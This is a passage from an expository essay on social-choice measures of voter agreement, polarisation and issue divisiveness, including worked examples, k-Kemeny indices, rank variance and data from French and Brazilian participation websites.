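To choose g, we must decide how much each additional supporter of a majority matters. With g = 1, every voter who joins the majority adds the same amount to the measure. With g = 0, a voter adds more by joining a large majority than a narrow one, and with g = 2 the voter adds less. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz show that only g = 1 makes the effect equal for every voter, and only g = 0 makes it proportional to the margin among the other voters. They don't claim that either choice is correct.

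When g = 0, squaring the margins amounts to measuring how often two random voters agree. If we draw two ballots at random, replacing the first before drawing the second, the probability that they order a given pair the same way is (1 + u²)/2. An older measure, *average tau*, also uses the agreement between two random ballots, but it doesn't replace the first, so it depends on the size of the group. Suppose two voters hold one ranking and a third holds its reverse. Average tau, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0. If we copy each ballot once, giving six voters with the same balance of opinion, it rises to 1/9. The condition about copying ballots excludes measures that change in this way.

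All these measures give every pair of issues the same importance. The same two economists argue in *Do we agree?* (2016) that important information is lost in this way, and that we should consider the profile as a whole. Alcantud and colleagues discuss an example of theirs, which compares these two groups:

| Group | Ballots |
|---|---|
| First | abc, abc, bca |
| Second | abc, acb, bac |

Each group is unanimous about one pair and splits 2 to 1 on the other two, so every measure in the family gives both the same score. But everyone in the first group ranks b above c, while everyone in the second ranks a above c, and most of the second group's members put a first. If agreement about the leading issues matters more, the second group is more cohesive. The Borda version of Alcantud's measure gives the first group 5/9 and the second 7/9.

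### Two different ways to disagree completely

In a 2015 talk on *Measuring Diversity of Preferences*, Hashemi and Endriss showed three groups of six voters and asked which is the most diverse. In the first, two voters hold each of the rankings abc, bca and cab. The second is a *polarised profile*, in which half the voters hold one ranking and half hold its reverse, here abc and cba. The third is a *uniform profile*, in which every possible ranking occurs equally often.

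Kendall's W is 0 for all three groups. The agreement index is 1/3 for the first group, where every pair splits 4 to 2, and 0 for the polarised and uniform groups, where every pair splits 3 to 3. Because these two groups have identical pairwise counts, no measure based only on those counts can distinguish them, as *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) notes.

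The plurality version of W does separate them, but it gives the polarised group the higher score, 0.25 against 0, because a and c each have three first places while b has none. The veto version also gives that group 0.25, because nobody in it puts b last. These scores reflect something the two camps share, but they aren't much use for detecting polarisation.

In a polarised group, a mediator might bring together representatives of the two camps, since each camp agrees internally, but a uniform group has no camps to negotiate between. Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz recognise that their measures can't distinguish the two profiles, and they see arguments for ranking either one as less cohesive. The polarised group contains two fully cohesive subgroups, but the opposition between them may lead to more conflict.

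Can, Ozkes and Storcken (2015), in *Measuring polarization in preferences*, treat polarisation as the sum of the antagonisms over pairs of issues. They prove that their measure is the only one that satisfies a set of conditions. It equals 1 minus the agreement index, so it is at its maximum for a uniform profile as well as for a polarised one. Hashemi and Endriss include the same number among their measures of diversity, and its complement is one of the measures of cohesiveness. Faliszewski and colleagues argue that it measures only disagreement, not diversity or polarisation. The uniqueness proof doesn't settle this question, since a formula can satisfy the conditions without measuring polarisation.

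### How many rankings does it take to represent a group?

To separate the two profiles, Faliszewski and colleagues allow more than one collective ranking. The *k-Kemeny distance* is the smallest possible total swap distance between the voters and k chosen rankings, with each voter matched to the nearest one. With k = 1, this is the total distance to the ordinary Kemeny ranking. With k = 2, we split the voters into the two camps that give the smallest total distance and find a Kemeny ranking for each.

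For the three groups of six, the distances are as follows.

| Profile | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc, bca, cab (two each) | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polarised | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One ranking represents the polarised and uniform groups equally badly. A second ranking removes all the disagreement from the polarised group, but leaves 4 swaps in the uniform group. Faliszewski and colleagues turn this into two indices. If κₖ is the k-Kemeny distance and N is the number of voters times the number of pairs, then

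polarisation = 2(κ₁ − κ₂) / N

diversity = (κ₁ + κ₂/2 + κ₃/3 + … + κₙ/n) / N

The polarisation index measures how much adding a second ranking reduces disagreement. The diversity index is high when disagreement remains even with many rankings. Dividing by k gives its later terms less weight.

| Profile | Agreement index | Diversity | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc, bca, cab (two each) | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
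| Polarised | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Running profile | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The running profile is the second most polarised, after the polarised profile. Five voters put a first and six put a last. The best pair of rankings is acb and bca, which are exact opposites, and using both reduces the total distance from 15 to 4. W and the agreement index show that these voters agree on very little, but do not show that they fall into two camps.

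A polarisation of 0.56 seems high for a uniform group. It is this high because, with only three issues, every ballot is close to one of two opposite rankings. Faliszewski and colleagues report 0.232 for eight issues, 0.13 for twenty and 0.024 for five hundred. The diversity of a uniform profile, however, keeps growing as issues are added. We should therefore compare these indices only between profiles with the same number of issues. The polarisation index also isn't designed for three or more camps. The first group in the table has three united camps but scores lower than the uniform group. The list of k-Kemeny distances shows the camps clearly, because it drops to 0 at k = 3, so it may be worth publishing the list along with the indices.

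To test the indices, Faliszewski and colleagues calculated them for 292 mostly randomly generated profiles, each with 8 candidates and 96 voters. They also measured how far each profile was from perfect agreement, from a polarised profile and from an approximately uniform one. Each index was high for profiles close to the corresponding extreme, and its correlation with distance from that extreme was stronger than −0.9. This is encouraging, but both the indices and the distances were based on swap distance, so the test can't show that swaps are the right thing to count.

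These indices are hard to compute. Even the case k = 1 is NP-hard, because it is Kemeny's rule. One shortcut is to choose the k rankings only from the voters' own ballots, which at most doubles the total distance. Finding the best ballots is also hard, so Faliszewski and colleagues used a search that replaces one chosen ballot with another whenever this reduces the total distance.

### When voters only approve or disapprove

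Many platforms don't ask for rankings. On an *approval ballot*, a voter marks each issue yes or no. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*, look for indices that work for these ballots.

The obvious counterpart of the agreement index averages, over all issues, the difference between the shares of voters who approve and disapprove. This measure is misleading when voters approve of few issues. In a simulation where 60 voters approved of each of 60 issues at random, it averaged 0.10 when the chance of approval was one half and 0.49 when it was one quarter. The voters had no more in common in the second case, but most of them disapproved of most issues, and the measure counts shared disapproval as agreement. The problem is worst when every voter approves of exactly one issue and no two choose the same one, which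 gives a value of 0.97.

The paper's preferred solution is to compare ballots using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for identical ballots, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation over all pairs of voters is close to 0 in both random cases. The paper then divides voters into groups, as with the k-Kemeny distances, and checks how much agreement increases within the groups. The table compares the random ballots with an election in which two equal camps each approve of their own half of the issues.

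| Election | Agreement | Diversity | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Random, half approved | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Random, quarter approved | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Here the result depends on the choice of agreement index instead of the choice of rule. Suppose that the first voter approves only of issue 1, the second of issues 1 and 2, the third of issues 1 to 3, and so on. Polarisation is 0.14 if we use the average correlation, 0.01 if we use each voter's distance from the majority's verdicts, and 0.47 if we use the variation in the distances between voters. The low values make sense if we think that these voters agree about which issues are best and differ only in how many they accept. The high value makes sense if we focus on the first and last voters, who disagree about almost everything.

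The paper also applies its indices to real elections. Most had very low polarisation, and on average their diversity was much higher than their agreement. French presidential elections were relatively polarised. Polarisation was especially low on Pol.is, an online discussion platform where users approve of one another's comments. Participatory budgeting votes, in which residents choose local projects to fund, were mostly diverse, though this may be partly because residents of most cities can approve of only a few projects.

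### Can we measure agreement without a rule?

The simplest way to measure diversity without a rule is to count the different rankings voters hold. The running profile has four. Hashemi and Endriss prove that this is the only way to compare the diversity of profiles if three conditions hold: diversity depends only on which rankings occur, unanimous groups are the least diverse, and adding the same new ranking to two groups does not change which is more diverse. The first condition is hard to accept as a description of public opinion, because it makes a group with one dissenter among 1,100 voters as diverse as a group split 550 to 550.

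The count is also too crude for most data. Hashemi and Endriss generated a million random profiles with 50 voters and 5 issues, and a million more by sampling from the course preferences of students in Kraków. Counting rankings produced only 22 different values for the random profiles and 13 for the student profiles. Adding up the swap distances between all pairs of voters produced 660 and 1,561 values, respectively.

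That second measure doesn't require a group ranking either. The eleven voters form 55 pairs, and the distances within those pairs add up to 90 swaps, or about 1.6 per pair. In the random profiles, this measure was also a good guide to when the choice of rule matters. As the distance between voters increased, cycles became more common, and plurality picked the same winner as Borda and Copeland much less often.

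But a measure that compares voters with one another still depends on how we measure the distance between two rankings. If we use swaps, we get the squared margins from the family of cohesiveness measures. If we use squared differences in position, we get Kendall's W. To see this, let dᵢ(x) be the difference between voter i's position for x and the average position, (m + 1)/2. The usual correlation between the rankings of voters i and j is the sum of dᵢ(x)·dⱼ(x) over all issues, divided by (m³ − m)/12. If we add this up over every i and j, including each voter paired with themselves, the numerators become the sum over issues of

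(d₁(x) + d₂(x) + … + dₙ(x))²

which is S, the spread of the position sums. Dividing by the n² pairs gives 12S/(n²(m³ − m)), which is W.

We can calculate W without adding up Borda scores, but we get the same number, with the same weaknesses. For three voters in a cycle, W is 0, whereas the measure based on swaps is 1/9. Someone who objects to Borda because it depends on how far apart voters place two issues should have the same objection to W.

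## Which issues divide people, and how does the scoring function change the answer?

Suppose ten people rank three issues, five in the order abc and five in the order cba. Every issue has a Borda score of 0.5, but everyone puts b second, while half the group puts a first and half puts it last. A service that published only the scores would present a and b as equally middling.

Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data*, call proposals like b "tepid" and proposals like a "controversial". They think this distinction is useful. People may need to discuss a controversial proposal before they vote on it, and two camps may be able to bargain if each cares most about a different proposal. The indices of agreement and polarisation in the last section can't show which proposals are controversial, because each index gives a single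 number for the whole group.

### Splitting the voters

If we already suspect what divides people, we can compare groups. For example, a proposal might win 60% of its comparisons among older voters and 40% among younger ones. But many surveys don't record age or politics, and the division that matters may be one nobody thought to ask about.

Navarrete and colleagues therefore use the rankings themselves to form the groups. To find the *divisiveness* of issue a:

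1. Pick another issue b, and split the voters into those who rank a above b and those who rank b above a.
2. Calculate a's score within each group, and take the size of the gap between the two scores.
3. Do this for every other issue in turn, and average the gaps.

If all the voters are on the same side of a split, the gap counts as 0. Step 2 can use any scoring function that gives each issue a number. With Borda scores that run from 0 to 1, divisiveness also runs from 0 to 1. In the opening example, divisiveness is 1 for a and c, and 0 for b.

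The table shows the calculation for the eleven voters, using Borda scores.

| Issue | Compared with | Score among voters who prefer it | Score among the others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a | c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | a | 0.833 | 0.2 | 0.633 |
| b | c | 0.833 | 0.2 | 0.633 |
| c | a | 0.667 | 0.3 | 0.367 |
| c | b | 0.7 | 0.333 | 0.367 |

Divisiveness is 1 for *a*, 0.633 for *b* and 0.367 for *c*. Five voters put *a* first and six put it last, so every split separates *a*'s supporters from its opponents perfectly. Seven voters put *c* second, so its score can't differ much between groups.

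These splits aren't always the sharpest ones. For issue b, the largest possible gap is 0.75, between the three acb voters, who put b last, and the other eight. Colley and colleagues show how to find the sharpest split quickly for Borda scores. We line up the voters by where they rank the issue, cut the line at each possible point, and keep the cut with the largest gap. With eleven voters, we check ten cuts instead of all 1,023 ways to divide them into two groups. Colley and colleagues found no such shortcut for Copeland scores.

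### Changing the scoring function

We repeat the calculation with other scoring functions. We divide Copeland scores by m − 1 so that they also run from 0 to 1.

| Scoring function | Highest score | Divisiveness of a | of b | of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a | 1 | 0.667 | 0.367 |
| Borda | b | 1 | 0.633 | 0.367 |
| Veto | c | 1 | 0.6 | 0.367 |
| Copeland | b | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Plurality, Borda and veto produce three different winners but rank the issues identically by divisiveness. The plurality winner, the issue the group "most agrees on", is also the most divisive, while the veto winner is the least divisive. A reader who compares the winner with the divisiveness ranking would therefore get opposite impressions of the group under plurality and veto.

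The order is the same for every other scoring vector. Under the vector (1, t, 0), an issue's score is a weighted average of its plurality and veto scores, with weights 1 − t and t. With three issues, both of those scores are always at least as high among the voters who prefer the issue as among the others, so the gaps between the two groups average with the same weights. The divisiveness of a therefore stays at 1 and that of c at 11/30, while that of b is 2/3 − t/15, which lies between them for every t from 0 to 1.

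In other profiles, an issue's divisiveness depends more on the scoring vector. Suppose half the voters rank the issues abc and half rank them cab. Issue c is last for one half and first for the other, so its divisiveness is 1 under any scoring vector. Issue a is first for one half and second for the other, which plurality counts as a division but veto doesn't. Issue b is second for one half and last for the other, which veto counts as a division but plurality doesn't.

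| Scoring function | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Veto | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The scoring vector determines which disagreements count. Someone who counts only first places to measure both agreement and division will miss any split between voters who find a proposal acceptable and voters who can't stand it.

Copeland produces a much bigger change in the running profile because it turns narrow majorities into whole points. Among the six voters who prefer b to a, b also beats c by 4 to 2, so it scores 1. Among the other five, b also loses to c by 3 to 2, so it scores 0. The gap would be no larger if everyone in the first group put b first and everyone in the second put it last. Issue c scores 1/2 in every group because it always beats one rival and loses to the other. Its divisiveness is therefore 0, although two voters put it first and two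 put it last.

A single ballot can change results like these. If one of the acb voters switches to abc, the Copeland divisiveness of b falls from 1 to 0.75 and that of c rises from 0 to 0.25 (counting a tie as no win, as Colley and colleagues do). Under Borda, both values change by only about 0.1.

Copeland divisiveness can also be positive for an issue that every voter ranks in the same position. Suppose four voters rank five issues, all of them put b second, and each puts a different issue first. Among the three who prefer b to a, b beats every rival by at least 2 to 1 and scores 1. The remaining voter puts a above b, so b scores 3/4. The other three splits give the same difference, so the divisiveness of b is 1/4. Colley and colleagues prove that Borda divisiveness is always 0 when every voter ranks an issue in the same position. If the aim is to find issues that some people like and others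 don't, this is a good reason to prefer Borda, regardless of how well Copeland chooses winners.

### How much should a small minority count?

The measure so far gives a split of one voter against nine the same weight as a split of five against five. Colley and colleagues add an optional weight for the size of the groups. If a share p of the voters prefers a to b, they multiply the gap for that split by

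(4p(1 − p))^α

where α is between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is 1 when the voters split evenly and gets closer to 0 as one group shrinks. With α = 0 the weight is always 1, which gives the original measure. With α = 1 the group sizes have their full effect.

The idea comes from research on incomes. Grandi explains that the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray separated polarisation from inequality in 1994. If widely spread incomes move to two levels, one fairly low and one fairly high, inequality may fall while polarisation rises. They assumed that very small groups should carry little weight.

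To show what the weight does, Colley and colleagues use ten voters and six issues.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | cadfeb |
| 4 | badfec |
| 5 | bedfac |

Nine voters put b first and c last, and one voter does the opposite. Five voters put a second and e fifth, and the other five reverse those two. Everyone puts d third and f fourth.

For b, every split separates the one dissenter from the other nine, so the gap is always 1 and the weight at α = 1 is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. The splits for a are more varied.

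| Issue a compared with | Score among voters who prefer a | Score among the others | Gap | Weight at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.8 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.36 |
| c | 0.467 | 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.36 |
| d, e or f (the same for each) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The averages come out as follows.

| Issues | Borda scores | Divisiveness of each, α = 0 | Divisiveness of each, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b and c | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.36 |
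| a and e | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.493 | 0.408 |
| d and f | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The most divisive issues are b and c when α = 0, and a and e when α = 1. The change occurs at an α of about 0.86, so most values in between give the same answer as α = 0.

The version with α = 0 is very sensitive to lone dissenters. If we enlarge the group to 1,000 voters, with one holding cadfeb, 499 holding badfec and 500 holding bedfac, b still has a divisiveness of 1, the maximum. At α = 1 its value is 0.004. An analyst who wants no minority to go unnoticed may accept this sensitivity, but one careless or malicious ballot would have the same effect as one sincere dissenter. For a headline list of divisive issues, I expect most readers to have something closer to α = 1 in mind.

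In the running profile, α hardly matters because every pair splits 6 to 5. At α = 1, every pair gets the same weight, 120/121, so the order doesn't change.

### What random opinions look like

A measure of division needs a baseline, because some gap between the groups is inevitable. Voters who prefer a to b already give one win to a that the others don't. The uniform profile, where every ranking occurs equally often, has no camps, so we can use it to measure this effect.

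Each of three issues a, b and c is equally likely to be the highest of the three, so one third of all voters rank a above both b and c. Half of all voters prefer a to b, so among them the share who also prefer a to c is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. By symmetry, the share is 1/3 among those who prefer b to a.

There are m − 2 issues like c. Including b itself, the average number of issues below a is 1 + 2(m − 2)/3 in the first group and (m − 2)/3 in the second. The difference is 1 + (m − 2)/3, or (m + 1)/3. Dividing by m − 1 to put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 gives the Borda divisiveness of every issue:

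(m + 1) / (3(m − 1))

For three issues this is 2/3, because the three rankings with a above b give issue a five points out of a possible six, and the other three give it one. As the number of issues grows, the value falls towards 1/3. All pairs split evenly, so α makes no difference.

Colley and colleagues print a different value, 1/(m − 1). That formula counts only the win over b, but voters who prefer a to b are also more likely to prefer a to the other issues. Later calculations by Ouaguenouni and colleagues agree with the derivation above. For 15 issues they report 5.33 on a scale that runs to 14, which is 0.38, whereas 1/(m − 1) would be 0.07. Random rankings of a hundred proposals would produce a divisiveness of about 0.35 for each one, which the printed formula would make look like evidence of a real split.

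Copeland scoring gives every issue in the uniform profile, which has no structure, the maximum divisiveness of 1. Among voters who prefer a to b, a beats every other issue by at least two to one, and among the rest it loses to every other issue. Colley and colleagues' claim that at most two issues in any profile can have maximal divisiveness is therefore false for Copeland. It is true for Borda, because an issue's Borda divisiveness reaches 1 only if every voter ranks it first or last.

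Unlike the agreement index, the measure distinguishes the uniform profile from the polarised one. With three issues and Borda scores, it is 2/3 for every issue in the uniform profile, and 1, 0 and 1 for the three issues in the polarised profile.

### Comparison with rank variance

Social scientists often measure polarisation by the variance of people's opinions. The counterpart for rankings is *rank variance*, the variance of the positions that voters give an issue. For the eleven voters, rank variance is 0.992 for a, 0.628 for b and 0.364 for c.

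Grandi objects that this measure is unrelated to the aggregation function. But it isn't free of one, because it treats every step down the ballot as equal, just as Borda does. In fact, rank variance is almost the same thing as Borda divisiveness with α = 1. Let p be the share of voters who prefer a to b, and let g be the gap in a's Borda score between the two groups, this time keeping a minus sign if a scores lower among the voters who prefer it. The number of issues a voter ranks below a is a sum of ones and zeros, with one term for each rival. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of its terms with the total, and the covariance for the term belonging to b is p(1 − p)(m − 1)g. Therefore

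rank variance of a = (m − 1) × the sum of p(1 − p)g over all rivals b

The formula for divisiveness at α = 1 has the same sum, except that it ignores the sign of g. If none of the gaps is negative, then

divisiveness at α = 1 = 4 × rank variance / (m − 1)²

With three issues gaps are never negative, so for the eleven voters the two measures give exactly the same numbers.

With more issues, gaps can be negative, and this changes how we should read the ten-voter example. Issues a, b, c and e all have a rank variance of 2.25, which corresponds to a divisiveness of 0.36. Issues b and c have this value, but a gets 0.408 because of its comparison with c. The nine voters who prefer a to c give a an average score of 0.467, while the one voter who prefers c to a gives it 0.8. This gap is negative, but the measure adds its absolute value instead of subtracting it. If we kept the sign, all four issues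 would tie. So the group-size weight removes the lead that b and c had at α = 0, but a and e move ahead only because the measure ignores signs.

With α = 0, divisiveness and rank variance can disagree sharply. In an example with 22 voters from Colley and colleagues, the two measures rank the issues alike once an error is corrected. They print a divisiveness of 0.037 for one issue, which would make it less divisive than two others with lower variance, but the correct value is 0.154. Ouaguenouni and colleagues give an example in which the measures do disagree. They imagine 15 issues and vary how voters rank one of them, while the others are ranked at random. Divisiveness here is on a scale from 0 to 1.

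| Where voters put the issue | Rank variance | Divisiveness, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Half first, half last | 49 | 1 |
| 5% first, 95% last | 9.31 | 1 |
| Equally often in every position | 18.67 | 0.38 |
| 19% first, 19% last, the rest exactly in the middle | 18.67 | 0.38 |

An issue that 95% of voters put last is half as contested as one that voters rank at random if we measure by rank variance, but as contested as one that splits the population evenly if we measure by divisiveness. I don't think either answer is wrong, since rank variance depends on how many people disagree with the majority and divisiveness depends on how far apart the two sides are.

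Neither measure separates the last two rows, although a population where most people are indifferent and two minorities feel strongly is very different from one with no pattern. Ouaguenouni and colleagues suggest also reporting the skewness of an issue's positions, which shows whether they lean towards one end of the ballot, and their kurtosis, which shows how heavy the tails are. In a 2017 online survey of French voters, Marine Le Pen and Jean-Luc Mélenchon would both count as high-disagreement candidates by variance alone, but skewness and kurtosis distinguish them. The data cover only people who ranked every candidate, who are probably unusually interested in politics.

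The measures disagree more often on some kinds of profile than on others. Colley and colleagues generated profiles with 100 voters and between 3 and 18 issues, 100 profiles for each setting, and ordered the issues by rank variance, Borda divisiveness and Copeland divisiveness, with α = 0 for the two divisiveness measures. Some profiles consisted of purely random rankings. The others came from an urn model, in which each ranking drawn goes back into the urn with extra copies, so that later voters are more likely to repeat it. They compared the orders by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

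Rank variance, Borda divisiveness and Copeland divisiveness put the issues in similar orders when there were only a few, but the orders became less similar as the number of issues grew. Borda divisiveness stayed closer to rank variance than Copeland divisiveness did, and the Borda and Copeland orders also became less alike. Grandi reports that with more than ten issues, the correlation between rank variance and either version of divisiveness is below 0.4. At a correlation of 0.4, two orders disagree on three in every ten pairs of issues.

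Borda divisiveness matched rank variance most closely for purely random rankings. Colley and colleagues suspect that this is because random voters split nearly evenly on every pair. The formula above confirms this, since α has no effect when the splits are even, and Borda divisiveness is then rank variance on another scale. It is harder to say what the low correlations mean for real opinions, because no issue in a purely random profile is truly more divisive than another, so all three orders mostly reflect chance.

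### What divided French and Brazilian participants

Navarrete and colleagues tried the measure on real proposals during the 2022 presidential elections in France and Brazil. They built two websites where people could assemble their own government programme from the candidates' policies, without seeing who had proposed each one.

| | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates whose programmes they used | 12 | 6 |
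| Proposals | 120 | 67 |
| Participants who described themselves in the questionnaire | 1,175 | 740 |
| Comparisons used to measure divisiveness | 217,034 | 49,390 |
| Share of men | 72% | 61% |

The participants were volunteers, mostly urban, highly educated and left-wing, and many lived near the universities that ran the project, in Toulouse and Recife. In France, 690 placed themselves on the left and 154 on the right. Navarrete and colleagues state that the results describe the participants and not the French and Brazilian electorates.

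The French site had 120 proposals, too many for anyone to rank, so it showed between four and six at a time. People first marked the ones they approved of and then ranked those. Navarrete and colleagues scored each proposal by its *win percentage*, the share of its comparisons that it won. This equals the Borda score when everyone ranks everything. But French participants never ranked the proposals they rejected, so a proposal's firmest opponents are missing from its score. Calculating agreement from the approvals instead of the rankings put the proposals in a very different order. The correlation between the two orders was only 0.3 in France and 0.38 in Brazil.

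The French proposals that people agreed on most, including 100% renewable energy by 2050, more staff for public hospitals and a higher minimum wage, were not the ones that divided them most.

| Proposal | Place by agreement | Divisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| France: a constituent assembly to found a Sixth Republic | 11th of 120 | 53.6% |
| France: no French soldiers in Ukraine | 89th of 120 | 53.2% |
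| France: French law above international law in the constitution | 38th of 120 | 51.8% |
| Brazil: abolish the ceiling on public spending | 41st of 67 | 70.7% |
| Brazil: more privatisation of state companies and infrastructure | 52nd of 67 | 67.8% |
| Brazil: investment in the armed forces and their missions abroad | 67th of 67 | 67.3% |

These proposals come from all parts of the agreement list. Differences in win percentage accounted for less than 3% of the variation in divisiveness in France and about 12% in Brazil. Navarrete and colleagues found a similar lack of correlation in people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and in judges' rankings of Olympic ice dancers, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on politics or on their unusual sample. A list of popular proposals therefore gives very little idea of which ones divide people.

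The top French proposals may well be divisive, but a value of 53% is less striking than it looks. For complete random rankings of 120 or 67 issues, the formula for the uniform profile already gives a divisiveness of about 34%. The French data also contain only about thirty comparisons for each pair of proposals, and chance differences between such small groups raise the average gap.

In the self-reported data, the largest differences were between left and right. In Brazil, the privatisation proposal won 75% of its comparisons among right-wing participants and 12% among left-wing ones. In France, leaving the Schengen agreements to restore border controls won 65% on the right and 27% on the left. Other divisions were smaller. For example, equal pay for men and women doing the same job ranked second among women in Brazil and 22nd among men.

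In a regression, win percentage and participants' self-reported characteristics (politics, sex, age, education and where they lived) together accounted for 54% of the variation in divisiveness in Brazil, but only 22% in France. The rest could come from divisions that the questionnaire missed, such as religion, or from noise.

Navarrete and colleagues also checked how much their results depended on the scoring function. The choice made little difference when they ranked proposals by agreement. The win-percentage ranking had correlations of 0.83 to 0.93 in France and 0.94 to 0.97 in Brazil with the rankings from four other methods, including Copeland and the Elo system used to rate chess players. But when they measured divisiveness, the win-percentage and Elo results were almost uncorrelated (−0.09 in France and −0.01 in Brazil).

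The way Elo works may be part of the explanation. Every proposal starts with the same rating and gains or loses at most ten points per comparison, so a proposal with few comparisons stays near its starting point however one-sided the results are. Once we split the participants into small groups, an Elo gap depends partly on how many comparisons each group made. Sparse data could also have made both rankings noisy. Either way, anyone who publishes a list of divisive proposals should first calculate it with a second scoring function, even if the list of popular proposals has already held up under one.

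## Does a good argument for a voting rule justify a divisiveness measure built on it?

Most work on divisiveness, including that of Ouaguenouni and colleagues, uses Borda scores. Endriss calls it a fallacy to defend this choice by citing arguments for Borda as a voting rule, such as the axioms that single it out. Those arguments are about which issue should win, and several scoring functions can produce the same winners but different results for which issues are divisive.

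### The same winners from different scores

His example has four voters, with the rankings abcd, bacd, abdc and badc. All four rank a and b above c and d, so they disagree only about the order of a and b and the order of c and d. Under the vector (3, 2, 1, 0), a averages 3 points among the voters who prefer it to b and 2 among the rest. Issue c averages 1 point among the voters who prefer it to d and 0 among the rest. Both gaps are one point, as are the gaps for b and d, so all four issues are equally divisive.

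Suppose that last place earns a tiny amount e instead of 0. The gap for c and d shrinks to 1 − e, which leaves only a and b as the most divisive issues. But Endriss argues that the winners stay the same. Borda totals are whole numbers, so two different totals are at least one point apart. If e times the number of voters is less than 1, the extra points can't make up that difference.

This argument leaves out ties. If one voter ranks the issues abcd and another ranks them dcba, every issue has 3 Borda points and all four win. Under (3, 2, 1, e) only a and d win, because each has a last place. The new vector therefore gives a slightly different rule, Borda with ties broken in favor of the issue with more last places. Merlin calls rules of this kind "composite" scoring functions.

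Two-voter profiles are enough to determine Borda's vector. The tie between all four issues requires s₁ + s₄ = s₂ + s₃. Under Borda, a and b tie for first when the ballots are abdc and cbad, which requires s₁ + s₃ = 2s₂. Together these equations make the gaps between consecutive scores equal, so only the scale and the starting point remain free.

Even if we ignore ties, any particular e works only up to some number of voters. Let e be 0.01, and suppose 101 voters rank the candidates abcd, 101 rank them dcba and one ranks them bacd. Borda elects b, with 306 points to a's 305. With the new vector, a's 101 last places add 1.01 points to its score, so a wins by 306.01 to 306.

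Unlike Borda, other scoring rules can elect a Condorcet loser. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, report that with three issues and 101 voters, plurality elects the Condorcet loser in 4.7% of the cases where there is one, while the vector (1, 0.4, 0) does so in only 0.1%. Someone who favours Borda because it works well in practice has little reason to reject a vector close to it. But a vector very close to Borda's also gives nearly the same divisiveness values, and in Endriss's example e only breaks a tie.

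We can still add a constant to the points or multiply them by a positive number, but doing so is harmless. The constant cancels when we subtract one group's average from another's, and the multiplier changes every issue's divisiveness in the same proportion.

The example therefore doesn't prove what Endriss wants it to, but the objection still holds with a different example. A scoring function doesn't have to add up points. We can put each issue's Borda score on a scale from 0 to 1, then square it or take its square root. Neither step changes the order of the issues or creates or breaks a tie, for any profile of any size. All three scoring functions therefore give exactly the Borda rule, but their gaps for the same four voters are very different.

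| Scoring function | Gap for a and b | Gap for c and d | Most divisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 0.33 | 0.33 | all four |
| Its square | 0.56 | 0.11 | a and b |
| Its square root | 0.18 | 0.58 | c and d |

A defender of Borda could insist that a group's score must be the average of the points its members give, which excludes the square and the square root. This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the case for Borda as a voting rule. Young's theorem shows that we can find the winners by adding up points, but not that the differences between the totals mean anything.

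The objection is even stronger when voters leave some issues uncompared. *Voting with Partial Orders* (Endriss and Fioravanti, 2024) shows that adding a constant to every score on ballots of one shape, but not on other ballots, then never changes the winners. Suppose one voter ranks abc in full, while another puts b above both a and c but doesn't compare those two. If each issue gets a point for every issue ranked below it, and voters are left out of splits on pairs they didn't compare, a has an average gap of 1 point and b has 0.5. Adding a point to every issue on the second ballot swaps the two values. So on a platform where people rank only some of the proposals, even the choice to average points doesn't determine which issues are divisive.

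### Measures that start from winners, whole profiles or pairs

Endriss considers two ways to avoid choosing a scoring function. One uses only the winners. We randomly split the voters into two groups, apply a voting rule to each, and define an issue's divisiveness as the average difference between its chances of winning in the two groups, with ties broken at random.

This ignores everything below first place. If half the voters rank the issues abc and half rank them acb, a wins in every group under any ordinary rule. No issue wins in one group and loses in the other, so all three have a divisiveness of 0, even though the voters agree completely about a and are evenly split over b and c.

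The measure can also pick out an issue that nobody disagrees about. Suppose three voters rank five issues axybc, bxyca and cxyab, and we use Borda to find the winners. There are three ways to separate one voter from the other two. Each time, the single voter's favourite (a, b or c) wins on one side, and x wins on the other with 6 points to at most 5 for any other issue. Because x wins on one side of every split and loses on the other, the measure rates it the most divisive issue, even though all three voters put it second.

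The other construction starts from an index of disagreement for the whole profile. We move an issue to the top of every ballot, so that nobody disagrees about it, and recalculate the index. If little disagreement is left, the issue must have been responsible for much of the original disagreement.

With three issues, this amounts to judging each issue by how people rank the other two. For the eleven voters, moving any issue to the top leaves a 6 to 5 split between the other two. Any index that treats voters alike and issues alike must therefore score all three issues as equally divisive, whereas Borda divisiveness put a well ahead of b, and b well ahead of c. Such an index must also give the three issues equal scores when one voter ranks them abc and another ranks them cba. Both voters put b in the middle, but b is part of as many disputed pairs as a or c.

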